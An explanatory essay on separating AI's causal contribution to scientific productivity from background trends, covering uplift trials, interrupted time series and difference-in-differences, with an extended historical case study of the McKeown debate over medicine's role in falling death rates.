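# Separating AI's contribution from background trends when measuring scientific uplift

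## What it means to credit AI with a gain in science

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), uplift means the improvement in an outcome that access to AI causes, compared with what the same people or field would have achieved without it. The outcome may be a novice's skill at the laboratory bench, a programmer's speed, the number of discoveries in a discipline or the progress of AI development itself. Governments and AI companies use uplift estimates when they decide how to regulate or release new systems, and economists want them because scientific progress drives long-run growth. Uplift is hard to estimate because instruments and methods were already improving before capable AI arrived, and researchers were already getting better at their jobs with practice. A gain made since then may therefore be due largely to AI or not at all.

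The meaning of "uplift" varies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, note that the UK's AI Safety Institute links it to the help AI might give people who intend harm, while OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model. They add that "uplift" presumes a gain, whereas the neutral statistical term, "treatment effect", also covers harm and no change. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that people do no better with AI.

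Any claim of uplift rests on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause under study. "Without AI" does not fully specify that counterfactual, because a comparison group always has some technology available. One of the 16 experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants. In some studies, the comparison group uses AI too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the uplift of one model over another and does not show how either group would have done without AI.

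A background trend is change that was under way, or would have happened, without AI. Epidemiologists call it secular change, which *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* defines in much the same way for any intervention. The attributable share is the fraction of an observed change that an analyst credits to one cause. Calculating it requires knowing the size of the background trend, which is the source of most of the difficulty.

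### Three questions that sound alike

Crediting AI with a gain in science can mean that AI helps a person at a task, that it caused some of a field's recent change, or that it has changed the pace of further progress. People often support one of these claims with evidence about another.

Help with a task is the easiest to measure, but how much it raises output is uncertain because people rearrange their work around a new tool. In a separate note, METR describes a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, the day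 yields four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between these figures, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the gain is 41%.

The measures differ more when the speed-up is larger. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, METR's figures become 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick. A log full of such jobs would show enormous time savings, even though the jobs might have produced very little that anyone wanted.

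In a trial for *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with some independence). After six months, these scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. The extra projects may yet lead to publications, since six months is a short time in which to finish a paper.

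AI's effect on a whole field depends as much on the stages it does not speed up as on the ones it does. If a project needs ten months at the bench and two of analysis, halving the analysis time shortens the project from twelve months to eleven. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, argue that gains in some tasks may do little for overall scientific progress while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) for *AI in Science* estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Yet Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The seven-hour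 figure measures time saved on tasks, not overall progress, and it is probably high for scientists at large because the survey recruited through online panels and may have attracted frequent AI users.

AI could raise a field's output once, or it could raise the rate at which output grows. Suppose a field's output grows 6% a year. AI might raise output by 10% immediately and leave growth at 6%, or it might give no immediate jump but raise growth to 8%. Output would be higher with the one-off jump for about five years, after which the faster growth would put the second path increasingly far ahead. Two years of data could therefore favour the change that matters less in the long run. Codreanu and colleagues write that AI would durably speed up productivity growth if it acted as what economists call an "invention of a method of invention". They add that growth could speed up even if AI did less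 than that, for instance if it only let scientists use more computing power in their research. They also cite a worry that predates AI, that new ideas are getting harder to find. If that is right, the background trend in some fields is downward, and AI could be contributing a good deal in a field whose output looks flat.

### A worked example

Suppose a research group's output grows 6% a year before it has AI, and 20% in total over the two years after. If the earlier trend had continued, output would have grown 12.4% over those two years (1.06 × 1.06 ≈ 1.124). The other 7.6 percentage points are growth above trend.

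But perhaps the group had used up its easier problems and growth would have slowed to 4% a year. Output without AI would then have reached 108.2, leaving 11.8 points to credit to AI. Or perhaps a new building was about to open and growth would have risen to 8%.

| Assumed yearly growth without AI | Output after two years without AI | Points left over | Share of the 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
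| 0% | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 4% | 108.2 | 11.8 | 59% |
| 6% | 112.4 | 7.6 | 38% |
| 8% | 116.6 | 3.4 | 17% |
| 9.5% | 119.9 | 0.1 | under 1% |

The observed facts are the same in every row. The rows differ in what they assume would have happened without AI, and that assumption moves the share of the gain attributable to AI from everything to almost nothing. The group's records from before AI arrived make some rows more plausible than others, but they don't establish which one is correct. For this reason, *Creating effective interrupted time series graphs* recommends drawing the continued trend as a dashed line, so that readers can see it is extended from the earlier data rather than observed.

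Even with the right row, the points left over belong to everything that pushed the group off its old path, which may include AI and may include a gifted new colleague. Crediting a favoured cause with whatever remains after ruling out the others is residual attribution, and it is only as good as the list of causes the analyst thought to rule out. (Where causes work only in combination, the gain may not divide into shares at all.)

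### Study designs and the changes they remove

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without AI, so they need a substitute for comparison, and study designs differ mainly in where they get one. The main danger is confounding, in which some other factor affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. For example, a laboratory that wins a large grant may buy AI subscriptions and also hire two more scientists. If its output then rises, the subscriptions may appear to be the cause even if the new scientists produced the increase.

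A before-and-after comparison uses the past as its substitute for what would have happened without AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, so average output per person might have risen because the mix of people had changed. Comparing each person with their earlier self removes that effect, along with every other fixed difference between people. On its own, it does not remove the background trend, because employees also gain experience and companies improve their procedures. In the worked example, this design credits AI with all 20 points.

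An interrupted time series uses the past trend, instead of the past level, as the baseline. The analyst fits a line to many measurements taken before a known date, extends it past that date, and looks for a jump or a change of slope. With time T counted from that date, and X equal to 0 before it and 1 after, the usual equation for the outcome is Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX, where β₁ is the old trend, β₂ the jump and β₃ the change in slope. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimated that admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower than the earlier trend implied.

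This removes a steady background trend and slow-moving influences such as the age of the population, but not the effect of a second event at about the same time. Italian hospitals had been introducing a new troponin test, which detects heart damage, since 2000, and a new test can change how many cases doctors find. That would be a recording change, which is a change in how people detect, classify or report events that looks like a change in the events themselves.

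The design suits AI less well than it suits a smoking ban. It needs a clear start and an outcome that responds quickly or after a known delay, but scientists took up AI gradually, and papers take a long and variable time to appear. An analyst who searches a series for a trend break, a date when its slope changes, will often find one near some AI release. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding what shape of effect to expect before looking at the outcome, because a shape chosen from the data may only fit chance fluctuations.

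Difference-in-differences estimates AI's effect by comparing the change in a group that has AI with the change over the same period in a group that does not. Suppose output grew 20% over two years in a research group with AI and 8.2%, or about 4% a year, in a similar group without it. The second group provides a measure of background growth that would otherwise be a guess, and the estimated effect of AI is 20 minus 8.2, or 11.8 percentage points. The method removes the influence of fixed differences between the groups and of any event that affects both equally, such as a change in journal policy. It depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without AI the two groups would on average have changed by the same amount.

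No one can test that assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without AI (Feng, Ganguli and colleagues, 2024, *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice*). Similar past trends in the two groups support it, but the usual statistical tests of those trends can miss a divergence when data are sparse. The estimate also depends on whether the analyst compares percentages or units. If the comparison group started at 50 and rose 8.2%, it gained 4.1 units, and subtracting that from the AI group's gain of 20 units credits AI with 15.9 units. Both calculations are legitimate, but the groups will rarely have parallel trends on both scales.

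The parallel-trends assumption is less plausible when participants choose their own group. *Estimating the causal effect of a quality assurance program*, a study of German hospitals, cites as a strength that every hospital had to adopt the programme, so hidden traits of volunteers could not distort the result. AI users are mostly volunteers, which invites selection effects, the distortions that arise because those who adopt AI, or who stay in a study, differ from the rest. Anthropic's researchers also followed about 250 social scientists who already used coding agents by choice. They produced more research than non-adopters, but when access was assigned at random, it did not increase the number of papers. Selection probably explains much of this gap, though the early adopters' greater practice with the tools may also contribute. Difference-in-differences can correct for adopters having always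 been more productive by a constant amount, but not for their productivity having already been rising faster than that of non-adopters.

A randomised trial assigns access to AI by chance, so the groups start out alike on average in skill, funding and ambition, and then live through the same events. Comparing them removes the background trend without anyone having to estimate it, along with confounding and selection into AI use. However, people can still decline to take part. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, found that more and more programmers declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI, which probably pushed the measured speed-up below the true one.

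A trial also can't easily prevent contamination of its control group, meaning that people who were supposed to work without AI use it anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that control participants may encounter AI in an ordinary search engine or use a commercial chatbot after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial can seldom get the drug on their own. In Anthropic's trial, 35% of the control group used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access to Claude Code. For data cleaning, the figures were 25% and 34%. The 14% rise in new projects is therefore the effect of offering one tool to people who could get others. If AI helps, the effect of having AI rather than none should be larger.

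A trial can give AI to some people, tasks or teams and withhold it from others, but it can't do this with a whole field such as biology. Claims about a field's recent change or future pace therefore rely on trend lines and comparison groups. The long dispute over why death rates fell is a useful model, because modern medicine was also a new technology that arrived while the outcome was already improving. The physician Thomas McKeown argued that medicine deserved little of the credit for the early decline, and both he and his critics had to reason about what would have happened without medicine.

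## How medicine's share of falling death rates was first calculated

Death rates in England and Wales fell for most of a century before doctors had antibiotics, yet until the 1950s most writers on the subject credited medicine with the decline. In articles from 1955 onwards and two books in 1976, McKeown argued that most of the decline had come too early for medicine to have caused it.

According to Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, McKeown also made the broader claim that the world's population had grown since the 1700s because of general economic and social change, not targeted medical or public health measures. In *The role of medicine*, McKeown (1976) went on to consider what this history implied for health services, medical education and research, so the debate over the size of medicine's share also became a debate about budgets.

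### McKeown's method

McKeown began by dividing the fall in the death rate among the causes of death. If the overall rate falls by 10 deaths per 1,000 people and the rate from tuberculosis falls by 2, tuberculosis accounts for 20% of the decline. *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline* (Mackenbach, 1996) reports that McKeown used this method to attribute 74% of the decline in England and Wales between 1848–54 and 1971 to infections. He also sorted infections by how they spread. *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* (Hinde and Harris, 2019) reports that, for the years up to 1901, he attributed about 44% of the decline to airborne infections such as tuberculosis, 33% to infections carried by water and food, 15% to other infections and 8% to everything else.

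He then looked for the date at which doctors first had an effective treatment or vaccine for each disease. For most infections this was the 1930s or later, when sulphonamides (the first widely used antibacterial drugs) and then antibiotics arrived. The exceptions included smallpox, which had a vaccine by about 1800, and diphtheria, which had an antitoxin by the late nineteenth century. The treatment could not have caused any fall in deaths before that date, but it might have caused the fall afterwards, although whatever had been reducing deaths earlier could still have been at work. The dates therefore gave only an upper limit on medicine's share.

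That left most of the decline unexplained, and McKeown looked for the cause by elimination. Microbes might have become less deadly, but he thought this likely for only a few diseases, such as scarlet fever. Sewers and clean water could have reduced cholera and typhoid, but would have done little about airborne infections, the largest group. Sanitation also became effective only after about 1880, when death rates were already falling. The remaining candidate was a rise in living standards, above all better food, which would have helped people survive infections.

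McKeown, Record and Turner (1975), in *An Interpretation of the Decline of Mortality in England and Wales*, applied the same reasoning to the fall in mortality from 1901 to 1971. Nearly half of the fall came from fewer deaths from airborne infections, a change they attributed mainly to nutrition. About a sixth came from fewer deaths from infections spread by water and food, which they attributed mainly to hygiene. Nutrition ranked as the most important influence largely because they had matched it with the largest group of diseases. They gave medicine some credit, for instance as the probable main reason for fewer deaths from syphilis and appendicitis.

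### Tuberculosis before and after streptomycin

Tuberculosis was McKeown's most important case. At the end of the nineteenth century it caused about one in five deaths in Britain, according to the Office of Health Economics (OHE, 1962). The death rate then fell by about 3% a year from 1900 to 1945. At that rate, it would have fallen by about three-quarters over the period (0.97^45 ≈ 0.25), so most of the twentieth-century decline happened before patients could get streptomycin, the first effective drug against the disease.

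McKeown estimated that streptomycin reduced the number of tuberculosis deaths by 51% between 1948 and 1971, but by only 3.2% over the whole period from 1848 to 1971. Both figures are percentages of the deaths that would have occurred without the drug, not of the decline in the death rate. They differ so much because only about 6% (3.2 divided by 51) of the deaths expected without the drug between 1848 and 1971 came after 1948.

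The physician Beeson (1977), in *McKeown's The Role of Medicine*, asked what the point was of calculating the drug's effect on deaths since 1848, when it arrived a century later. The 51% figure is an estimate of how much the drug helped once it was available, while the 3.2% figure is an estimate of the share of the disease's toll since 1848 that it prevented. A health minister deciding whether to buy the drug in 1950 would have needed the first figure, but a historian explaining the long decline might reasonably want something closer to the second.

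Beeson also objected that McKeown used "streptomycin" to mean all drug treatment of tuberculosis. Isoniazid, introduced in 1951, soon replaced streptomycin as doctors' first choice. This criticism affects McKeown's wording more than his arithmetic, because his 51% covers deaths up to 1971 and so should include lives saved by isoniazid. But a reader who took the label literally would credit streptomycin with lives saved by other drugs and overlook how much treatment improved after 1948.

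### The American calculation

In *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* (1977), John and Sonja McKinlay asked whether McKeown's conclusion held in the United States. They adjusted death rates for changes in the population's age and sex, and found that deaths fell from 17.54 per 1,000 people in 1900 to 5.39 in 1973. By 1950, 92% of that fall had already happened, and the steep rise in medical spending came later.

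They studied ten infections: tuberculosis, pneumonia, influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough, measles, scarlet fever, typhoid, smallpox and poliomyelitis. Each had declined, had adequate records and had a treatment or vaccine commonly credited with the decline. They left out infections of the digestive system because doctors had not diagnosed them clearly enough.

For each disease, they dated the intervention to the first year a drug or vaccine came into widespread or commercial use, which could be later than its discovery or first trial. Smallpox vaccination dated from about 1800, before their figures began. Other dates included 1930 for diphtheria and whooping cough, 1935 for pneumonia, 1943 for influenza, 1955 for poliomyelitis and 1963 for measles.

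The calculation multiplies two fractions. Pneumonia accounted for 11.7% of the total decline in the death rate, or about 1.42 deaths per 1,000, and 17.2% of the decline in pneumonia deaths came after 1935, or about 0.24 deaths per 1,000. The product is 2.0%, the largest share of the total decline that medicine could have caused through pneumonia under this method. Influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough and poliomyelitis together added about 1.5 percentage points, for a total of 3.5%.

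This calculation favored medicine in one respect, because it credited treatment with the entire fall in death rates from those five diseases after the chosen dates. The McKinlays themselves called that assumption unlikely. It also let them avoid extending the earlier trend past the date of intervention, as an interrupted time series does. They considered such projections dubious because the error in a fitted line grows quickly beyond the data used to fit it. The whole later decline is an upper limit on treatment's contribution, provided deaths from the disease would not have risen without treatment.

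But the McKinlays also called 3.5% a reasonable upper limit for medicine's total contribution to the decline, which their figures don't support. They left tuberculosis out of the 3.5% because they judged its fall after the drugs arrived to be negligible. Tuberculosis was the largest contributor, at 16.5% of the total decline, so if even a tenth of its fall came after the drugs arrived, including it would add 1.65 percentage points. All ten diseases together made up slightly less than 40% of the total decline, so 3.5% is an upper limit only if medicine also did almost nothing about the other 60%.

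They left out heart disease, cancer and stroke because no specific intervention could explain any fall in deaths from them. That makes medicine's contribution hard to calculate by this method, but it is not evidence that the contribution was zero.

### Nutrition as the remainder

McKeown compared his argument to Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. But his list of possible causes was incomplete. Mackenbach points out that he hardly considered changes in behaviour, such as better personal hygiene and the spread of birth control, which probably improved the health of mothers and children. McKeown also held nutrition to a lower standard of evidence than medicine. He offered circumstantial evidence that the food supply had improved, but no direct evidence that better food had caused the fall in deaths.

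This is residual attribution. Ruling out medicine was often correct, since streptomycin, for example, cannot have saved anyone in 1900. The mistake was to treat that as evidence that food had caused the fall in death rates.

The historian Robert Woods later re-examined the English figures with better data. According to Hinde and Harris, he was broadly sympathetic to the view that tuberculosis had made the largest direct contribution to the decline, but he found little support for the claim that better diet explained it. He concluded that the infection had become less virulent, though he had no direct evidence for that either. McKeown and Woods therefore attributed much the same unexplained decline to different causes.

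Simon Szreter, another historian, argued that the list left out politics. In a 1988 critique, which Colgrove summarises, he objected that "rising standards of living" lumped economic growth together with social reform. Wages may rise without anyone planning it, but a town gets a sewer because people campaign for it and others agree to pay. Szreter gave more weight to public measures such as clean water and milk. He also argued that some of the social changes McKeown regarded as beneficial had done harm, since rapid urban growth produced crowded and badly built housing. Szreter (2002) returned to the role of politics in *The McKeown Thesis*, arguing that McKeown's account had neglected the redistributive philosophy and practical politics of the public health movement.

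McKeown credited sanitation with much of the decline in infections carried by water and food. His disagreement with Szreter was largely about how much those infections mattered and when they fell. Mackenbach agrees with Szreter that reformers also improved housing and workplaces, and that less crowding and better ventilation could have reduced airborne infections too. This weakens McKeown's reason for ruling out sanitary reform as a cause of the decline in airborne infections, the largest group of diseases.

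The geography of the decline gives each of them some support. Hinde and Harris compared 588 areas of England and Wales between the 1850s and 1901–10. Deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs fell roughly in parallel in town and country, although towns received most of the sanitary investment, so it is hard to explain the fall in tuberculosis mainly by urban sanitation. Deaths from diarrhoeal diseases, by contrast, fell earlier and faster in towns between the 1860s and the 1880s, as we would expect if sanitation was working. But some of the improvement seems to have come before large increases in sanitary spending. Later studies of clean water have tried to measure its effect more directly.

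### What the death records could support

All these calculations depend on knowing what people died of, and nineteenth-century death certificates are a poor guide. In McKeown's figures, deaths from nephritis, a kidney disease, fell from 615 per million people in 1848–54 to 46 in 1971, while deaths from rheumatic heart disease rose from 64 to 88 per million. Beeson thought the rise in heart disease could not be real, and suspected that some of the early "nephritis" was really caused by enlarged prostates. If he was right, part of the apparent change in disease came from changes in how deaths were recorded.

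Fevers posed a more serious problem because McKeown's argument depended on how a disease spread. Typhus is spread by lice and typhoid by contaminated water, but the Registrar General, who published the statistics, listed both as "typhus" until 1869. The combined death rate fell from 0.88 per 1,000 in the 1860s to 0.38 in the 1870s. Hinde and Harris see no obvious way to tell how much of this fall came from each disease. A fall mostly in typhoid would be evidence for the effect of clean water, while cleaner clothes and bodies would more likely explain a fall mostly in typhus.

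Szreter argued that McKeown had also confused tuberculosis with bronchitis and pneumonia, and so had misdated the decline in tuberculosis and exaggerated its importance. Sumit Guha replied that nineteenth-century doctors could tell tuberculosis of the lungs from other chest diseases, chiefly because it struck at different ages and did not vary with the seasons. Hinde and Harris kept tuberculosis as a separate category on the strength of this. In their reconstruction, life expectancy rose by 9.05 years between the 1850s and 1901–10, and lung tuberculosis accounted for 25% of the gain. Infections from water, together with typhus, accounted for 17%, and scarlet fever for 13%. Another 39% came under "other causes", so more than a third of the improvement had no named disease attached to it. (These are shares of years of life gained, which give more weight to children's deaths than McKeown's shares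 of the death rate did.)

The McKinlays defended the use of death records by arguing that errors can cancel out. They cited a comparison of doctors' diagnoses with autopsies in 9,501 deaths. Autopsies confirmed only 67% of the diagnoses of rectal cancer, but they also revealed almost as many cases that doctors had missed, so the total was about right. This is a fair defence of a total at a single date, but measuring a trend also requires the pattern of errors to stay the same, and it changed. In 1901, for example, the Registrar General moved several kinds of death from one category to another. The McKinlays made a better argument when they pointed out that bad records weaken the case for medicine as much as the case against it.

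### The choice of period

Suppose a disease kills 100 people per 100,000 each year. Better living conditions reduce this to 20 over half a century, and then a new drug reduces it to 2. The drug prevented 90% of the remaining deaths, but it accounts for only 18 of the 98 points by which the rate fell, or about 18%. If the analyst starts counting in the year the drug arrives, its share is 100%. Both shares are correct, but a reader who sees only one will probably misjudge the drug's contribution.

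Beeson reports that the physician Walsh McDermott made a version of this complaint, calling McKeown's tuberculosis graph "the fallacy of the stretched abscissa". On an axis that runs from 1838 to 1970, the line slopes down with only a slight bend when the drugs appear. McDermott plotted the same figures for 1930 to 1970 and got a very sharp drop after 1947. Mackenbach quotes another critic, who observed that the bow isn't a better weapon than the rifle just because English archers at Agincourt did better than English riflemen on the Somme.

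In the Netherlands, deaths from infectious diseases fell faster after antibiotics arrived, even though they were already low. Mackenbach found that they fell by 4% a year between 1921 and 1939, and by 10% a year between 1947 and 1968. For tuberculosis, the rate of decline rose from 6% to 16%. He found no sign that food, housing or other living conditions had begun to improve faster after the war. Public health programmes might explain part of the change for tuberculosis, since the Netherlands introduced pasteurised milk in 1940 and mass X-ray screening in 1949. But tuberculosis deaths fell much faster than new cases did, which suggests that more patients were surviving the disease.

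Medicine also looks more important in recent periods. Between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, life expectancy for Dutch women rose by 5.86 years. Mackenbach calculated that about two-thirds of this gain came from fewer deaths from conditions that doctors had become able to prevent or treat, although he thought crediting medicine with all of that decline was too generous. Bunker (2001), in *Medicine matters after all*, similarly accepted that medicine's role had been small earlier in the twentieth century but maintained that it has an important effect on health.

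### Mackenbach's recalculation

Mackenbach then estimated how much medicine directly contributed to the whole decline in Dutch death rates between 1875–79 and 1970. He kept McKeown's basic approach but replaced single figures with ranges, and he included treatments and diseases that McKeown had largely set aside. Each row below multiplies a disease group's share of the total decline by the fraction of that group's decline that occurred in the relevant years, and by the fraction he assumed was due to medicine.

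| Part of the decline | Share of total decline | Fraction in the relevant years | Assumed due to medicine | Medicine's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known infections, after 1946 | 46% | 14% | 25–75% | 1.6–4.8 points |
| Known infections, 1900–46 | 46% | 57% | 5–20% | 1.3–5.2 points |
| Infections hidden under other causes | 20–30% | as above | as above | 1.2–7.0 points |
| Digestive diseases, after 1930 | 3% | 23% | 30–70% | 0.2–0.5 points |
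| Conditions around birth, after 1930 | 4% | 35% | 30–70% | 0.4–1.0 points |
| Total | | | | 4.7–18.5 points |

Some evidence supports the range of 25% to 75% in the top row. If deaths would have kept falling by 4% a year without antibiotics but actually fell by 10%, antibiotics account for about 60% of the later decline. Mackenbach widened the range because the earlier trend might have slowed or sped up. The result, 1.6 to 4.8 points, is not far from the McKinlays' 3.5%.

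Most of the gap between that figure and 18.5% comes from assumptions that are harder to check. Before 1946, doctors isolated tuberculosis patients in sanatoria, traced their contacts and advised them on diet, but Mackenbach had no good evidence of how well this worked. He argued that it would be irrational to treat missing evidence as proof of no effect, and assumed that medicine was responsible for 5% to 20% of the decline in those years. He then scaled up the result to allow for infections that doctors had recorded under other names. Rounding at this stage adds about half a percentage point to the upper limit. The recalculation shows that medicine's share could have been several times what the McKinlays allowed, but not that it was. Even at the top of the range, more than four-fifths of the decline had some other direct cause.

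The calculation also leaves out medicine's indirect effects. Many Dutch sanitary reformers were doctors who used medical knowledge to argue for sewers and teach parents about hygiene. Whether a sewer that a doctor campaigned for counts as medicine or public health is partly a matter of definition, and a different definition would change medicine's share even though the historical facts are the same.

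### What became of McKeown's thesis

McKeown's critics conceded much of his central argument about timing. Beeson called it undeniable that forces other than medical practice had produced the greatest improvements. McKeown was right to correct people who credited medicine with the whole decline, because much of it came before the treatments. But he was wrong to credit nutrition with most of the decline that medicine didn't explain.

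His account of population growth fared worse. In 1981 E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield published a history of England's population based on parish registers from 1538 onward. They found that the growth McKeown had attributed to falling death rates was due more to rising birth rates. In 2002 Colgrove wrote that subsequent research had "largely discredited" McKeown's conclusions, although most historians still accepted that curative medicine had done little to reduce mortality before the mid-twentieth century.

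Readers also drew conflicting political conclusions from the thesis. Colgrove describes how some took it as a reason to spend on social conditions instead of hospitals, while others used it to argue that governments need not do much about health at all. Opponents of vaccination have cited the McKinlays' paper. The McKinlays called this "an egregious misinterpretation" when Kindig (2020) raised the matter. A vaccine introduced late in a disease's decline may account for little of the historical fall in deaths and still keep the disease from coming back.

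Colgrove thinks McKeown's work has stayed relevant longer than its conclusions because it raises the question of whether targeted interventions or a broader redistribution of resources would do more for public health. Historians have not agreed on a new general explanation for the decline in mortality, partly because so many possible causes were changing at the same time.

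## What trials and natural experiments added to the mortality debate

McKeown and the McKinlays mainly compared when death rates fell with when treatments were introduced. This comparison limits how much of the decline a treatment could explain, but it doesn't measure the treatment's effect once people had it. Randomised trials can measure that effect, and so can natural experiments, in which events outside a researcher's control bring an intervention to some places earlier than others.

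### The streptomycin trial

Streptomycin was scarce and expensive after the war, and the British government bought only 50 kilograms from the United States in 1946, according to *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), a history of drug treatment for tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that because the drug was so scarce and the course of the disease so hard to predict, it would be unethical not to compare streptomycin with bed rest, the standard treatment. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which ran the trial, agreed.

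In *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, Crofton (2004) describes the design of a trial he worked on as a doctor. The patients were aged 15 to 30 and had recent, fast-moving tuberculosis in both lungs. All of them got bed rest, and a card in a sealed envelope determined whether a patient also got streptomycin. Random numbers determined the order of the envelopes, so doctors could not steer the most promising patients towards the drug. Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing who had received the drug.

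After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%), compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone (29%). (The Clinical Times gives the bed-rest death rate as 27%, which would be 14 deaths.) The trial needed a control group because lung tuberculosis often heals by itself. Some patients improved impressively on bed rest alone, and without that comparison doctors would probably have credited the drug with similar recoveries among the patients who took it. The MRC had no control group in its trial for tuberculous meningitis because it would not withhold the drug from children who were otherwise almost certain to die. The result was still easy to interpret, since doctors already knew what would have happened without treatment.

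In lung tuberculosis, streptomycin's advantage stopped growing. Another 8 patients in the streptomycin group and 9 in the control group died over the following six months, bringing mortality for the year to 22% and 46%. Many patients on the drug had improved and then deteriorated as their bacteria became resistant to it.

A drug that halved deaths over a year could still account for little of a century's decline. A trial measures a drug's effect on the people who receive it, but the effect on a country's death rate also depends on how many people receive the drug and how many are still dying of the disease when it becomes available. By the time British doctors could generally prescribe streptomycin, on 1 November 1949, the tuberculosis death rate had fallen by about three-quarters since 1900.

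Suppose a disease kills 200 people per 100,000 each year at the start of a century and 50 by the time a drug arrives. The drug halves the risk of death, and a trial would show that same effect regardless of when the drug arrived or how many patients got it. If one patient in five gets it, the rate falls from 50 to 45, and the drug accounts for 5 points of the 155-point fall since the start of the century, or about 3%. If every patient gets it, the rate falls to 25, and the drug accounts for 25 points out of 175, or 14%. Had everyone been able to get the drug at the start of the century, it would have prevented 100 deaths per 100,000 in the first year.

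The effect of drug treatment also grew as doctors learned how to use it. They began to combine streptomycin with other drugs, and by 1964 Crofton's team in Edinburgh was reporting cure rates of 100% for lung tuberculosis, which not long before had killed half the people who developed it. The 1948 trial soundly measured the effect of giving young adults streptomycin alone for a few months, but that effect was much smaller than the benefit patients would soon get from drug treatment.

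### Clean water in American cities

Researchers could not randomly assign clean water to cities, but American cities began cleaning their water at different times, some starting with sand filtration and others with chlorine, which kills microbes. Researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences with many starting dates. If deaths fall in a city soon after it begins treating its water, and do not fall at the same time in cities that have yet to begin, the treatment is a likely cause.

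The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller applied this method to 13 cities between 1900 and 1936 in *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005). Leaving out some control variables, their equation was:

ln(M) = β₁F + β₂C + β₃FC + city effect + year effect + city trend

M is the death rate in a given city and year. F equals 1 once the city filters its water and 0 before, and C is defined the same way for chlorination. The FC term lets the effect of having both differ from the sum of their separate effects. The city effects remove lasting differences between cities, and the year effects remove the influence of events that affected all cities equally. The city trend lets the logarithm of each city's death rate follow its own straight line over time. The other controls included the make-up of the population and the city's death rates in the previous five years.

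Cutler and Miller estimated β₁ at −0.16, β₂ at −0.02 and β₃ at 0.05, for a combined effect of −0.13. That is 13 log points, or a fall of about 12.2% (e^−0.13 ≈ 0.878). The overall death rate in these cities fell by 30% over the period, so clean water's share was 12.2 ÷ 30, or 41%. They had published 43% because they divided the 13 log points by the 30% fall. The error mattered more for infants, where the combined effect was 46 log points, or a fall of 37%. In *Erratum*, they lowered clean water's share of the fall in infant deaths from 74% to 59%.

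Even the corrected calculation probably overstates the share, because it applies the full effect of both technologies to the average city. Chicago, one of the 13 cities, did not filter its water until 1947.

It is also surprising that all waterborne diseases together contributed only about 5 percentage points of the 41%. Another 20 came from pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria, which do not usually spread through water. Perhaps people weakened by bad water were more likely to die of other infections, or the equation may have picked up some other improvement in the same cities at the same time. In Cutler and Miller's favour, they found no significant effect on deaths from cancer or diabetes, as we would expect if the cause was clean water rather than a general improvement in health or record-keeping.

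### The re-examination

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, extended the study to 25 cities and to 1940. They kept the city effects, year effects and city trends, but dropped the earlier death rates. They also added other measures that cities took around the same time, such as treating sewage, bringing in water from distant reservoirs and limiting bacteria in milk. If a city filtered its water and cleaned up its milk within a few years of each other, the estimated effect of filtration may include the effect of cleaner milk unless the analysis accounts for both.

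The study found that filtration reduced infant deaths by 11–12% and total deaths by 1–2%, though the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the other measures clearly reduced deaths. Infant deaths in the cities studied fell from 383 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 80 in 1940. Without filtration, the 1940 rate would have been an estimated 97, so filtration accounts for 17 of the 303 fewer deaths per 100,000, or about 6% of the decline.

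In their results, chlorination appeared to increase infant deaths by 9–10%, which is hard to believe. That estimate shrank and lost significance under small changes to the model, whereas the filtration estimate for infants held up. But since the method can produce a false harmful effect for chlorine, its null results for sewage treatment and cleaner milk deserve some caution.

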